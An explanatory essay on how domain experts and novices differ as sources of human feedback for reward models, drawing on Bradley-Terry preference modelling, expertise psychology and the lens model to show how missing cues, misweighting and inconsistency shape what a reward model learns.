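# How domain experts and novices differ in the feedback they give to learning systems

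## Human feedback, reward models and what makes someone an expert

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments. People compare a system's outputs, a second model called the reward model learns from their choices to score outputs, and training then changes the system so that its outputs score higher. Some of these people are specialists, such as doctors or programmers, and others have no training in the subject. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how experts and novices make judgments, and much of what they found bears on what a reward model rewards.

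Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) give a medical example in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*. They worked with two practising physicians to write two chatbot answers for a 35-year-old man with a cough, a runny nose and a slight fever. One answer followed clinical guidelines and recommended rest, fluids, steam inhalation, and paracetamol if the fever went above 100°F. The other also recommended rest, fluids and steam, but added five days of antibiotics, which do nothing against the viruses that cause colds. The physicians knew that the antibiotic plan broke the guidelines, but included it because patients in India often get that treatment.

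The researchers showed both chats to 100 people on a Bangalore campus, along with similar pairs about a child's diarrhoea and a tension headache, and asked each time whose advice they would accept. Fifty-four people preferred the overprescribing bot on at least two of the three illnesses, which is too close to an even split to mean much. But schooling made a large difference. Among the 50 people who had not gone past grade 12, 72% preferred the overprescriber, compared with 36% of the 50 with a degree. One participant objected to the guideline answer, saying "We can take rest by ourselves." The physicians wrote the answers but did not vote, so the study does not directly compare doctors' preferences with patients', and the published shares pool the three illnesses. Still, the less-schooled group mostly preferred the advice that the physicians had written to be wrong.

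If a developer trained a chatbot on votes like theirs, the reward model would tend to score answers prescribing unneeded drugs above answers advising rest, and the chatbot would gradually prescribe those drugs more often.

### How comparisons become a reward

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the procedure into four steps. Annotators, the people who supply the judgments, rank several outputs. Where more than one person ranked the same outputs, the developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority vote. They then fit a reward model that can score any output, including ones nobody has ranked, and finally use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring outputs more likely. (Direct preference optimisation, a common alternative, skips the reward model and trains on the comparisons themselves. It depends on the same choices, so annotators' mistakes get in either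 way.)

Developers ask annotators to compare answers because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Annotators usually rate each pair on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", which developers often reduce to A or B before training. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the other one and may still be wrong. An annotator who sees two answers that both prescribe antibiotics for a cold still picks one, and the reward model learns from that choice.

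The simplest reward model is linear:

r = w · x

Here x is a list of numbers that describes an output, with one number for each feature. A feature is a measurable property, such as the length of an answer or whether it prescribes a drug. The list w holds one weight per feature. The dot means that each feature is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. The total, r, is the reward. In reward models for language models, a neural network computes the features from the text instead of using a hand-made list, but the last step is typically still a weighted sum.

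Getting from rewards to choices takes an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry rule, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−beta · w · (xA − xB)))

P(A over B) is the probability that a person picks output A over output B, xA and xB are the feature lists of the two outputs, and exp is the exponential function. Beta is the rationality coefficient, which measures how reliably the person's choices follow their own weights. At beta = 0, the person is equally likely to pick either output. When beta is large, they almost always pick the one with the higher reward.

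Suppose two features describe the answers about the cold: whether the treatment suits the cause of the illness (1 or 0), and whether the answer prescribes medicine (1 or 0). The rest-and-fluids answer is xA = (1, 0) and the antibiotic answer is xB = (0, 1). A physician with weights w = (2, 0.5) gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 0.5, a gap of 1.5. With beta = 1, the physician picks A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or 82%.

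Fitting a reward model runs this calculation backwards. The developer has the choices and searches for the weights that make those choices most probable. With a single pair of answers, the fitted gap is just the logarithm of the odds. The shares that Raghunath and colleagues reported imply that 166 of the 300 individual choices in Bangalore went to the overprescribing bot. Treat all of them as votes on one question and the fitted gap is ln(166/134), about 0.21 in favour of overprescribing. That is a small number, but training pushes toward the higher score whatever the size of the gap. (Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the original model, which softens the push.)

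A feature's fitted weight can also differ from what a simple comparison would suggest. In *MedArena* (2026), practising clinicians compared answers from language models. The answers they preferred had a median length of 4,386 characters, against 3,804 for the others. But length did little to explain their choices in a Bradley-Terry model that also included the other style features. Its weight was near zero, while bold text and lists had statistically significant weights.

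### Where two judges can differ

Two people can disagree in this formula in three places: the features in x, the weights w, and the coefficient beta.

A novice may lack a feature altogether. Only two of the 100 people in Bangalore mentioned that antibiotics don't work against viruses as a reason for preferring the guideline answers. Removing only "suits the cause" from the physician's list lowers the probability of choosing rest from 82% to 38%, because only the prescription is left to judge by.

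Someone can also have the feature but misweight it, meaning that their weights differ systematically from the ones that predict the quality at issue. One participant said, "Even if viral, we can take antibiotics, it will help." This person knew that an illness can be viral but thought it didn't matter much. With weights of 0.5 for suiting the cause and 1.5 for prescribing a medicine, the probability of choosing rest would be 27%.

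A low beta represents inconsistency, which is random variation in how a person applies their own weights from case to case. If the physician has the original weights but a beta of 0.2, the probability of choosing rest is 57%. Inconsistency moves the probability toward 50% but never changes which option is more likely, so a developer can average it out by collecting more comparisons. If the people giving feedback all lack the same feature, however, more comparisons make the wrong answer more certain.

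Raters' inconsistency is often large. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. If all the comparisons were equally clear and nobody had really changed their mind, this means people picked the answer they truly preferred 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), which corresponds to a value of about 1.4 for beta times the reward gap.

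Disagreement between people is harder to interpret. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The experts may have had different weights, or they may have had the same weights and a modest beta, meaning their choices were somewhat noisy.

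Beta and w enter the formula only as a product, so doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling beta. We can therefore infer from choices alone how a person's weights compare with one another, but we can't distinguish someone who cares mildly and chooses carefully from someone who cares a lot and chooses carelessly. Most reward models use a beta of 1 for everyone and pool the votes.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had crowd workers and a more educated group judge the same kinds of answers, some with deliberate errors. They reported the results as Elo ratings, a chess scoring system that uses the same curve as Bradley-Terry on a different scale. Crowd workers rated long answers with several major factual errors above short correct ones (1025 to 970), while the more educated group rated them below (892 to 1029). These ratings imply that a crowd worker would pick the long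 wrong answer about 58% of the time and a member of the other group about 31%. The crowd's ratings also covered a range only about half as wide. A low beta could produce this narrower range, but so could crowd workers with conflicting weights. The educated group judged only 200 comparisons, so its individual ratings are rough.

### Who counts as an expert

Wu and Aji called 20 people experts because they held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but the questions they answered needed no special knowledge. Credentials such as degrees are the easiest test of expertise to apply. Researchers also use years of experience, reputation among colleagues and measured performance, and these tests can identify quite different people.

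People with credentials once learned the material, but they may not act on it. Raghunath and colleagues cite a survey in which up to 88% of doctors reported prescribing antibiotics to patients with viral infections. Even a panel of fully qualified doctors might have given rest and fluids fewer votes than one would expect.

Years of practice do not reliably make someone an expert. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) reviews evidence that people's skill levels off unless their work keeps challenging them, so that 10,000 hours of elementary medical cases will not produce a master diagnostician. Early studies of clinical psychologists found that practitioners diagnosed no better than psychology students.

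Reputation works best as a sign of expertise where colleagues can see results. Firefighters who say that a fire would have spread less under a different captain are drawing on what they have seen. Where results are hard to see, colleagues may have little to judge by except how confident people seem. Across the workshops in *Expert Status and Performance*, people's ratings of their own expertise correlated at 0.85 with their peers' ratings of them, so a peer rating adds little to a self-rating.

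Measured performance is the strictest test of expertise. Larrick and Feiler define expertise as domain-specific knowledge, acquired through experience or training, that leads to superior and reproducible performance. The performance requirement excludes their example of an astrologer who reasons fluently and consistently about the stars but predicts nothing. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in *Domain General Models of Expertise*, also define expertise by objective performance, but they note that no single task captures performance in some fields. A musician, for example, may sight-read superbly but improvise badly.

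Many judgments have no answer key, which makes expertise harder to identify. *Criteria for performance evaluation* (Weiss, Brennan and colleagues, 2009) tested an index for such cases that uses only the judgments themselves. It favours people who give different verdicts on different cases and the same verdict when a case is repeated. An expert should score well, but so would an astrologer who applied false rules consistently. The checks that AI developers run on annotators have a similar weakness. Coyne describes two common ones, agreement with labels that the developers wrote and agreement with other annotators. Annotators who make the same mistake as the developers and the other annotators will pass both.

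For training a reward model, expertise should be defined by performance. An expert is a person whose judgments on the task are reliably better than those of untrained people, and a novice is a person without the relevant training or practice. Most studies of AI feedback rely on credentials instead, so the people they call experts are usually those with qualifications.

Whether developers should seek out experts depends on what they want to learn. Coyne argues that if annotators are supplying evidence about a fact, developers should prefer people with the relevant knowledge, but if the aim is to learn what a community finds acceptable, a representative sample needs no special qualification. The participants in Bangalore answered a question about which advice they would accept, and their votes accurately record that. A developer would be mistaken to read those votes as evidence about which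 treatment works.

### When experience produces skill

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent decades documenting the errors of expert intuition, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, had documented its successes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found that they agreed on when to trust it. The environment has to be regular, so that the cues a person can observe have a stable relation to what happens next. The person also needs a real chance to learn those regularities, through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback. Confidence is a poor guide, since intuitions without any skill behind them feel much the same to the person who has them.

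Short-range weather forecasting meets both conditions. Air pressure and wind patterns predict rain, and forecasters find out within a day whether they were right, then try again. Larrick and Feiler report that when meteorologists gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time.

Long-range political forecasters have little chance to learn from experience, because each situation is close to unique, the outcome arrives years later, and people then argue about what it meant. Kahneman and Klein report that in Philip Tetlock's long study, highly educated specialists forecast distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers did.

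Feedback can also be quick, plentiful and misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called such settings wicked environments. His best-known example is an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues. His hunches kept coming true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was spreading the disease. Treating colds with antibiotics is a milder example. Nearly everyone recovers from a cold, so nearly every course of antibiotics appears to have worked. One participant in Bangalore said, "Antibiotics are a guarantee," which is a reasonable conclusion from personal experience. Doctors see the same recoveries, but they also have training based on other people's controlled studies, which Larrick and Feiler call collective learning. On this question, the physician's advantage over the patient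 probably comes more from that training than from clinical experience.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, attributed expert performance even more to the task. Researchers who thought poorly of experts had mostly studied fields that deal with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while those who admired experts had studied static subjects such as physics. Shanteau expected experts to perform well when the subject matter is stable, the judgment concerns things rather than people, the problem recurs and can be broken into parts, and feedback is available. Professions that did well included livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and grain inspectors, while those that did badly included stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors. Reviewers still explain differences between fields this way, including Thomas and Lawrence (2018) in *Assessment of expert performance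 compared across professional domains*.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. An auditor may be excellent with accounts receivable and much weaker at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule, so "hire experts" is an imprecise instruction. The same pattern appears in AI feedback. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts revisited cases where their verdict on an AI-written report differed from an AI judge's. Those working a little outside their exact speciality switched to the AI judge's verdict more often than those within it. Some of that switching may be reasonable, because the AI judge's explanation sometimes cleared up a detail they didn't know, but it also means that their feedback partly repeats the AI judge's verdicts.

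Task structure also affects how much better experts do than novices. *The Moderating Effects of Problem Characteristics on Experts' and Novices' Judgments* argues that the gap should be widest on moderately structured problems, because novices can manage a problem with a clear procedure and even experts are lost on one with almost no structure. In an experiment on a moderately structured problem, experts used fewer but more informative inputs, judged more consistently, and were more accurate than novices.

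### Two ways of studying experts

Researchers in naturalistic decision making, a tradition Klein helped to found, study experienced people at work. The early subjects were commanders of firefighting crews. Klein's team expected them to compare two options, but found that they usually considered only one, which they recognised from past fires and ran through in their heads before acting. Much of what such people know is tacit, meaning it shows in their judgments but they cannot readily state it, so researchers take them back through particular incidents and ask about the cues they used.

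In judgment analysis, a researcher instead gives a judge many cases with known cues, records the judgments, and uses regression to estimate how much weight the judge put on each cue. The lens model adds a matching analysis of the outcomes, so the researcher can compare the judge's weights with how the cues relate to the outcomes. Lewis Goldberg used judgment analysis in 1970 to study 29 clinicians who were separating psychotic from neurotic patients on the basis of 11 personality-test scores. A linear reward model is nearly the same as the regression model of a judge, except that developers usually fit it to comparisons. Asking an annotator which property of an answer matters, and how much, is closer to Klein's interviews.

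## Which cues experts and novices attend to

Goldberg could estimate how much weight the clinicians gave each test score because they all worked from the same list of scores. Most people who give feedback don't get such a list. Someone comparing two chatbot answers has to find the cues themselves, and only the cues they notice can affect which answer they pick.

Noticing can go into the linear formula as a switch on each feature:

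r = n1 · w1 · x1 + n2 · w2 · x2 + …

Here n is 1 if the person notices the cue and 0 if they don't, and w is how much the cue matters to them when they notice it. Suppose one of two answers recommends a drug that reacts badly with something the patient already takes. An annotator who would care a great deal about the reaction but misses it (w = −3, n = 0) makes the same choices as one who sees it and doesn't care (w = 0, n = 1). A reward model fitted to either annotator's choices would give the reaction a weight near zero. But pointing out the reaction would change the vote only of the annotator who missed it.

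### How recognition directs attention

Klein's work with fire commanders gives the most detailed account of how experienced people come to notice things. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 commanders with an average of 23 years' experience about 32 difficult incidents. The researchers identified 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently. At 127 of them, the commander recognised the situation as typical and responded in the usual way. Commanders compared options at fewer than 12% of the points.

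In the recognition-primed decision model, a person first matches the situation to a familiar pattern. The pattern indicates which cues matter, what to expect next, and which action is typical. If there is time, the person imagines carrying out the action, then does it, adjusts it, or drops it and considers another.

At a fire in a plastics factory, the commander saw smoke coming from the front of the building, took it for a simple fire, and aimed his hoses at the source. Smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds of water reaching the seat of a fire. He watched for this, and when the colour didn't change, he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. He then sent a crew to open the roof, and they reported that a section at the back felt spongy. Any roof can feel spongy to someone inexperienced, so he went up to check it himself. He agreed with the crew and ordered everyone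 off, because the fire was probably right below.

Smoke that stays the same colour is a cue only to someone who expected it to change, so a novice at the factory could have seen it and learned nothing.

In another incident, a firefighter sprayed what looked like the seat of a house fire, and the water had less effect than it should have. The house was also very hot and very quiet. He didn't know what was happening, but he ordered his crew out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense" for his decision. Klein and colleagues think he had noticed that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water didn't match the usual pattern.

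ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* treats imagining how an action would play out as a separate loop, which experts often use but don't always need. One commander used it when a semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from a sign support on a highway overpass. The standard rescue harness fastens from the front. He imagined turning her over to attach it and saw that this would endanger her and his crew, so he rejected it. He rejected a second standard device for the same reason, then thought of the belt firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which buckles from behind. All this took less than a minute. But ladder belts are made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, and the woman slipped through hers and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists.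 He hadn't thought of it because rescue crews no longer considered rope a main tool.

These interviews are limited evidence about expertise. The commanders described events from memory, and the researchers had to infer many of the decision points because the commanders rarely felt that they had made a decision. The study had no novice group and didn't assess whether the decisions were correct. The commanders also had to come up with an action, while an annotator gets two finished answers. The effect of recognition on attention probably carries over to annotation. A physician who recognises an answer about a cold as a typical case of overprescribing knows to look at the cause of the illness, and notices omissions because they know what to expect in a good answer.

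### Surface objects and underlying principles

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) compared the patterns that experts and novices recognise in the same material. They asked eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to group 24 textbook mechanics problems by how they would solve them.

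Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average and sorted the problems nearly the same way the second time. The undergraduates grouped problems that contained the same objects, and explained their piles with phrases like "blocks on inclined planes". The PhD students grouped problems by the law of physics that solves them, such as the conservation of energy, even when the objects had nothing in common. They also took longer, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30, perhaps because finding the law takes extra work.

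The researchers then assembled 20 problems in which the objects and the laws varied separately. Two of these problems were identical except for the question at the end. A novice sorted the set by objects, and put two momentum problems under "Conservation of Energy" because they mentioned energy. A physics professor, who had already spent a good deal of time on the problems, sorted all but one by the law the researchers had assigned. A fourth-year physics student also used laws, but kept force problems with springs apart from those with inclined planes. The paper reports only one person's sort at each level, so this part is more of an illustration than a test.

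Experts and novices mostly agreed on which words were important but drew different cues from them. When eight experts and eight novices circled the words that helped them judge how hard each problem was, their choices overlapped heavily, and the experts' words were almost always a subset of the novices'. Asked what had led them to their approach, two physicists mentioned cues like a "before and after situation" or the absence of external forces, which they had to derive because the problems don't state them directly. Chi and colleagues call these second-order features. Two novices mostly named things in the text, such as friction and gravity.

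One problem describes a block of mass M that falls from a height X onto a spring, and asks about the spring's maximum compression. An expert was already thinking of energy after reading the phrase about the block and the height. Her approach was to set the energy the block has at the top equal to the energy stored in the spring:

M · g · (X + c) = ½ · k · c²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, k is the stiffness of the spring and c is the compression. A novice saw gravity and a spring, recalled a force formula for each, and set the two forces equal, M · g = k · c. That gives the compression at which the spring just holds the block's weight, which is less than the maximum. The height has also dropped out, although the novice had read it. An annotator comparing AI-written solutions to this problem could likewise read every word of both and still lack the cue that separates the right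 one from the wrong one.

Later studies make the contrast less sharp. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, asked people whether two mechanics problems would have similar solutions. Experts mostly relied on the underlying structure, but surface similarity still made their judgments clearly worse. Novices mostly relied on surface features, though they could use principles. Mason and Singh, in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, gave three whole classes a similar sorting task that included some of the original problems, and their results differed from those of Chi and colleagues. The eight undergraduates in the Chi study were unlikely to represent all beginners, and a pool of untrained annotators will probably include some who see the principle.

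### Whether experts use more information

The experts in Chi's study circled fewer words than the novices, which suggests that expertise may not mean taking more into account. Ettenson, Shanteau and Krogstad (1987) tested whether it does by working out statistically which cues affected each person's judgments in a group of auditors and a group of students. Both groups used about three significant cues, but only the auditors relied mainly on one of them.

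Two people can use the same three cues and usually make opposite choices because they weight the cues differently. As an invented example, suppose the auditor's weights are (2, 0.5, 0.5) and the student's are (1, 1, 1). Option A is better on the first cue, and option B is better on the other two. Under the auditor's weights, A scores 2 and B scores 1, so with a beta of 1 the auditor picks A 73% of the time. The student's weights reverse the scores, so the student picks A 27% of the time.

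Shanteau reviewed five studies in *How much information does an expert use? Is it relevant?* (1992) and argued that experts don't generally use more information than novices, but are better at judging which information is relevant.

Studies of how people search for information mostly fit this argument. In *The effects of expertise and information relevance on information search strategy* (Lebsack, 2001), 40 human resources professionals and 40 undergraduates chose among six candidates for a job as a museum curator, and could look up eight attributes of each candidate. When some of the attributes were irrelevant, the professionals looked up less than the students, who looked up about as much as they did when all the attributes were relevant. The professionals also changed their strategy to suit the information, while the students tended to use one in which a candidate's strengths couldn't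 make up for a weakness. Lebsack didn't measure whether the professionals picked better curators, so they may have searched more efficiently without making better choices.

*The screening of new product concepts* reports a similar pattern among 62 people in the software and pharmaceutical industries. Those with more expertise searched for less information about a product idea when its attributes were favourable or mixed. Expertise was also associated with less time spent searching, while experience was associated with more. This is another reason not to use years on the job as a measure of skill.

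Larrick and Feiler see no clear consensus on whether experts use more cues than novices. When researchers ask people to think aloud, experts typically mention more cues than novices do, and better ones.

The disagreement probably comes partly from counting different things. Think-aloud studies count the cues a person mentions, search studies count the items a person looks up, and regressions count the cues that detectably move the final judgment. An expert could mention ten cues, look up five and rely mostly on one. A regression also misses any cue that the researcher left out of the cases, which may include the derived cues that experts rely on. So the evidence that experts are selective is stronger than the evidence that they use few cues. The regression count is the most relevant for a reward model, because the model is trained only on the annotator's choices and not on the cues the annotator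 considered and set aside.

### When trained people use the wrong cues

Experts don't always ignore irrelevant cues. *Reducing the influence of irrelevant information on experienced decision makers* (Gaeth and Shanteau, 1984) found that irrelevant material swayed the judgments of 12 students experienced at judging soil. A lecture on the problem barely helped. Interactive training with practice reduced the effect and made the judgments more accurate, and when the researchers retested five of the judges more than a year later, the benefit seemed to have lasted. All the judges had the lecture before the practice, so the study doesn't show whether practice alone would have worked as well. But it suggests that telling annotators to ignore the length of an answer, for example, may do less than having them practise on examples.

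Training can even make people worse. Yates, McDaniel and Brown (1991), in *Probabilistic Forecasts of Stock Prices and Earnings*, asked 14 undergraduates and 17 graduate students in finance courses to forecast the share prices and earnings of 31 companies. The graduates had taken a median of five finance classes, compared with three for the undergraduates, and more of them had worked in finance. For each company, the students divided 100% among six ranges of possible change. The researchers scored each forecast with

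score = (f1 − d1)² + (f2 − d2)² + … + (f6 − d6)²

where f is the probability given to a range, and d is 1 for the range that turned out to be right and 0 for the others. Zero is a perfect score and 2 is the worst possible.

Someone who knows nothing and assigns each of the six ranges a probability of one-sixth always scores (5/6)² + 5 · (1/6)², or about 0.83. Both groups did much worse than that. On prices, the median score was 1.15 for the undergraduates and 1.20 for the graduates, and on earnings it was 1.10 and 1.25.

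Students can easily score badly by being too specific. A student who puts 60% on one range and 8% on each of the others scores 0.19 when the favoured range is right and 1.23 when it's wrong. A student who picks that range no better than chance is right one time in six and scores 1.06 on average. The graduates' forecasts were further from equal probabilities than the undergraduates', and varied more from company to company in ways that had little to do with what happened to the companies. Yates and colleagues call this useless variation scatter. On earnings, the graduates' scatter was about one and a half times the undergraduates'. The groups were about equal in their other skills, such as matching their average forecast to how often each outcome occurred.

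Yates and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that the graduates had learned about more cues and believed in some that predicted nothing. An undergraduate who knows few cues has less reason to give different forecasts for different companies. The data can't rule out that the graduates instead used good cues badly or applied their own rules inconsistently. The participants were also students forecasting a single quarter, in a market where prices are very hard to predict, so the result doesn't show that professional investors do worse than beginners. Still, a course can teach people new cues faster than experience corrects their mistaken beliefs about them. The researchers describe a comparable case in medicine, where experienced physicians' diagnoses respond to symptoms that have no reliable relation to the patient's condition.

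### Expert reasoning and poor predictions

Experts know more than novices and reason differently, yet often predict poorly, a wider problem that Colin Camerer and Eric Johnson called the process-performance paradox. According to Hambrick's (1998) summary of their 1991 review, regression equations are often more accurate than experts, and in some fields training improves predictions but experience doesn't. For example, full-time radiologists were no better than advanced medical students at finding lesions in abnormal lungs.

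Camerer and Johnson put much of the blame on configural rules, in which the effect of one cue depends on another. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, had found that two stockbrokers combined 11 factors configurally to a substantial degree when rating the growth potential of stocks.

A simple configural rule for graduate admissions is to consider only applicants who have both good grades and good test scores. If each cue is coded as 1 for good and 0 for not good, the rule gives a reward of 1 to (1, 1) and 0 to everyone else. No linear reward model with only these two cues can reproduce this. Good grades alone get a reward of 0, so their weight must be 0, and the same goes for test scores, but then the two together would also get 0. The model needs a third feature, grades times test scores, which is 1 only when both are good.

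People like rules that combine cues because they are easier than weighing every cue and make good stories. In Hambrick's summary, a woman hallucinates a raven next to her husband's head and says it reminds her of Edgar Allan Poe's poem. A clinical psychologist concludes that she imagines dying or leaving her husband alone, like Poe's Lenore. The raven and the poem together suggest an explanation that neither would suggest separately. Six cues make 15 pairs, so an expert can usually find a combination that explains a particular case, but the same combination may not work for other cases.

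But configural rules sometimes work. The firefighter in the hot, quiet house was responding to a combination of cues, and doing so probably saved his crew. Heat, noise and the effect of water go together reliably in fires, so a firefighter can learn what it means when they don't. A psychologist gets few chances to find out whether an interpretation of a raven was right. Using derived cues or clever combinations shows that someone has a rich understanding of the subject, but whether that understanding helps them predict anything depends on the conditions for learning that Kahneman and Klein described.

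### Which features end up in the feedback

A reward model can learn about an underlying principle only from people whose choices depend on it. If undergraduates like Chi's compared AI-written physics solutions, their choices would mostly reflect objects, keywords and familiar formulas. Experts' choices would reflect the principle, but the model could still fail to learn it. If every good solution in the data also contains the word "energy", rewarding the word fits the experts' choices just as well as rewarding the physics. Chi's 20 problems suggest that developers can address this by including pairs in which the wording doesn't match the principle, such as two solutions to a momentum problem where the wrong one mentions energy.

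When one cue settles nearly every comparison for an expert, such as an auditor, a developer can learn little from the expert's choices about how they weigh the other cues. To learn those smaller weights, the developer needs pairs that are tied on the main cue.

Some cues matter only in certain situations. At the plastics factory, the commander could locate the fire from the colour of the smoke only because water was already on the fire. A linear reward model would give smoke colour the same weight in all situations, unless someone added a feature for the combination of smoke colour and water. A neural network can learn such combinations without an added feature if it sees enough examples, but if psychologists kept rewarding interpretations like the one about the raven, it would learn that rule too.

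Irrelevant cues do the most harm when annotators rely on the same ones. Pooling the forecasts of many finance students would cancel out much of the error from their individual theories about which stocks go up, but not the error from a theory they had all learned in the same course.

Developers can try to add missing cues by giving annotators a list of things to look at. A study of skin diagnosis by Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman (2004), which Larrick and Feiler describe, suggests that this helps novices but hurts more experienced people. The researchers showed physicians photographs of skin conditions, sometimes after a list of every visible sign. The lists were accurate, but only some of the signs were relevant to the diagnosis. Residents, who were the novices in this study, diagnosed more accurately when they read the list first, while family doctors and dermatologists became less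 accurate. A list of only the relevant signs might not have hurt them, but a developer would already have to know which signs are relevant to write one.

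## Separating wrong weights from inconsistency

Someone who only counts an annotator's mistakes can't tell whether wrong weights or inconsistency caused them. Researchers can use the lens model to measure the two separately, as long as they eventually learn the right answers.

### The lens model equation

The psychologist Egon Brunswik drew a diagram with the outcome on one side, a person's judgment on the other, and the cues in between, like a lens. The Brunswik Society (2025) describes an early use of this diagram by Kenneth Hammond in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four scores on the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared their estimates with the patients' results on a standard IQ test. The median correlation was 0.47, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

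Lens model researchers call this correlation achievement. It could be as low as 0.47 because inkblot scores are a poor guide to IQ, because the clinicians weighted the scores wrongly, or because they were inconsistent. To find out which, a researcher uses regression to fit one linear formula to the outcomes and another to the person's judgments, both from the same cues. An equation that Ledyard Tucker published in 1964 connects the two:

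ra = G · Re · Rs + C · √(1 − Re²) · √(1 − Rs²)

- ra is achievement, the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- Re is predictability, the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear prediction of them from the cues.
- Rs is consistency, the correlation between the judgments and the linear formula that best reproduces them.
- G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It equals 1 if the person weights the cues in the same proportions as the formula for the outcomes.
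- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. The part of the equation that contains it is the residual term.

The equation comes from splitting each outcome into the formula's prediction and a leftover, and splitting each judgment the same way. The leftovers from a regression are uncorrelated with the cues, so the predictable part of the outcomes is uncorrelated with the leftover part of the judgments, and vice versa. Any correlation between judgments and outcomes must therefore come from a correlation between their predictable parts, between their leftovers, or both.

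If we scale outcomes and judgments to each have a standard deviation of 1, the predictable part of the outcomes has a standard deviation of Re and the leftover has √(1 − Re²), because their variances add up to 1. For the judgments, the corresponding standard deviations are Rs and √(1 − Rs²). The covariance of two quantities is their correlation times both standard deviations, so the predictable parts contribute G · Re · Rs and the leftovers contribute C · √(1 − Re²) · √(1 − Rs²). The sum of these two terms is the covariance of judgments and outcomes, which equals their correlation because both have a standard deviation of 1.

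A low G indicates misweighting or unnoticed cues, and Rs plays roughly the part that the rationality coefficient plays in a reward model.

But Rs reflects more than inconsistency. A psychologist who always applied the same configural rule would be consistent and still get a low Rs, because no linear formula reproduces the rule. Showing people the same cases twice is a cleaner test of consistency. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, cite an average correlation of 0.78 between professionals' first and second judgments of the same cases, and 0.73 in medicine.

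### Two judges with the same accuracy

Suppose two nurses estimate how long patients will take to recover. The cues on the chart predict recovery well but not perfectly (Re = 0.8), and the leftovers are unrelated (C = 0). Nurse A has nearly the right weights but applies them erratically, with G = 0.95 and Rs = 0.60. Nurse B has poor weights and applies them almost without variation, with G = 0.60 and Rs = 0.95. Their achievement is

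A: 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.456

B: 0.60 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.456

If recovery depended on only one of two unrelated cues, A's weights could be 0.95 on that cue and 0.31 on the useless one, while B's could be 0.6 on the useful cue and 0.8 on the useless one. B gives more weight to the useless cue than to the useful one, yet is exactly as accurate as A.

Replacing each nurse with the linear formula that best reproduces their judgments raises Rs to 1, because a formula gives the same answer every time. A's formula reaches 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, but B's reaches only 0.60 × 0.8 = 0.48.

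Having the nurses judge every case four times and averaging their answers would have a similar effect. If their errors were independent each time, A would rise to 0.63 and B to 0.47. B needs better weights, since perfect weights would raise B to 0.76, the same as A's formula, with no change in consistency.

### Replacing judges with models of themselves

Psychologists call this replacement judgmental bootstrapping (statisticians use "bootstrapping" for something else). A person judges many cases, a researcher fits a regression to the judgments, and the formula judges new cases in the person's place. It seems odd that the formula could be more accurate than the person it copies, since the regression uses no information about outcomes.

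Goldberg's *Man vs Model of Man* (1970) explained why a formula modeled on a clinician's judgments could be more accurate than the clinician. Boredom, tiredness, illness and distractions lead clinicians to judge the same case differently on different occasions, and this random error can only make their judgments less accurate. The formula keeps the clinician's weights but leaves out the error.

The model's accuracy is G · Re. Subtracting the person's achievement gives the gain from bootstrapping:

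gain = G · Re · (1 − Rs) − C · √(1 − Re²) · √(1 − Rs²)

The part before the minus sign is the gain from perfect consistency. It is largest for people who have good weights but apply them erratically, which is why nurse A's formula gains 0.30 and nurse B's only 0.02. The part after the minus sign is the loss from discarding the leftovers, which may contain useful information as well as noise. If C is large enough, the person outperforms the model.

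*Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) reviewed 11 comparisons between experts and models of experts. The models were more accurate in eight, less accurate in one and tied in two. Armstrong recommends such models for complex situations where judgments are unreliable but have some validity, like nurse A's.

It also seems to describe some students in an experiment by MacGregor and Slovic. Four groups estimated runners' marathon times from four cues about each runner, and their achievement ranged from 0.39 to 0.63. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) reports that models of these students were more accurate than the students by 0.16 to 0.24. The students evidently had a reasonable idea of what makes a runner fast but didn't apply it consistently.

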